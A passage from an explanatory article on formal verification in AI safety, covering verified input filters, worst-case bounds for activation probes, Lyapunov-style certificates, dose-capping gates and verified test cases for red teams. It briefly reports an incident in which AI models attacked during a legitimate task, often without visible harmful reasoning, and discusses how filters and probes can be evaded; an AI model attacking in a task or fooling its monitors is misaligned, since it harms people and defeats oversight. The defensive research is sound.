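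But faster proofs don't provide a definition of harm or a model of the human body, which critics had always seen as the main difficulty. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that as proofs scale up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. Ammann also thinks countries are less likely than before to agree in time to run powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". The programme now concentrates on general tools for proofs and on cybersecurity, where a specification can refer to code instead of the whole world. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work, so the two sides agree more about such narrow uses than their dispute suggests.

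### Input filters

A filter that recognises dangerous requests can be small enough to verify, and the result is useful if the permitted set of inputs contains real text. For small edits, a developer may not need a verifier, because running the entire filter, including the embedding, on every edited version gives an exact answer about the actual system. A 60-character question has 5,640 versions with one character replaced by another on a standard keyboard, and about 15.6 million with two replaced. With three replacements there are about 28 billion, and bounds that rule out many versions at once become worthwhile.

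Rewordings are harder because nobody can list them all. Casadio and colleagues found that training a classifier on the worst points inside the boxes raised the share of boxes they could verify without reducing how many new sentences the boxes contained. They recommend publishing that number and the rate of embedding errors alongside the share of boxes verified. A filter's certificate also covers only requests that look dangerous, so it wouldn't have stopped Mythos 5, whose task was legitimate.

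### Probes

A probe's exact worst case is often trivial to compute. A linear probe computes w·a + b from the activations a and raises an alarm when the result is positive. Changing a by a distance of at most ρ can lower the result by at most ρ‖w‖. If the result is 3 and ‖w‖ = 2, no change shorter than 1.5 can prevent the alarm. For a quadratic probe, finding the worst case is a trust-region problem.

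This is a convenient way to compare how easily small disturbances could fool different probes, but it doesn't show which activations real text can produce or whether a probe detects the right thing. In AISI's replay of the incident, models explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model, so even a perfect detector of such reasoning would have missed the other attacks.

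### Small controllers and gates

The argument for exact worst cases is strongest for small controllers like ACAS Xu. For these systems, engineers can use a few physical quantities to define both the permitted inputs and the dangerous behaviour, and verifiers can finish their proofs.

For longer sequences, Ammann proposes neural certificates. One kind is a learned version of a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to each state of a system. If V falls at every step until the system reaches its target state, the system settles there. Checking this means showing that the maximum of

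V(next state) − V(current state)

is below zero over all other permitted states, which is a worst-case input problem. Training can produce V by trial and error, because the proof doesn't depend on where V came from. What remains uncertain is the formula for the next state. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if it departs from the model.

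A small verified component can also limit a language model that nobody can verify. If a gate caps every requested drug dose at 5 milligrams, the pump never receives a higher request, whatever the model's worst case is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. It is feasible to prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a list, because the proof only concerns strings of letters, but proving that it rejects every harmful sequence would require biological knowledge we don't have.

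### Known answers for red-teaming

Exact answers can also improve the tests that developers already run, because researchers can use them to measure q, a search's success rate when a bad input exists. Researchers can train many small networks, use a complete verifier to identify which have bad inputs, and give those to the red team without the answers. If the red team's method succeeds on all 50 independent cases, q is at least 94% for cases of that kind, with 95% confidence.

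Verified cases have an advantage over planted ones because they include bad inputs that arose unintentionally in training. The cases have to be selected fairly, though. Removing every case that a simple gradient attack can solve, as some competition benchmarks do, would make q look too low.

This use doesn't require a definition of harm or a proof about a large model. Its weak point is that results from small networks may not carry over to large ones. A method that finds every bad input in small networks may still miss a trigger in a language model, where the search space is far larger.
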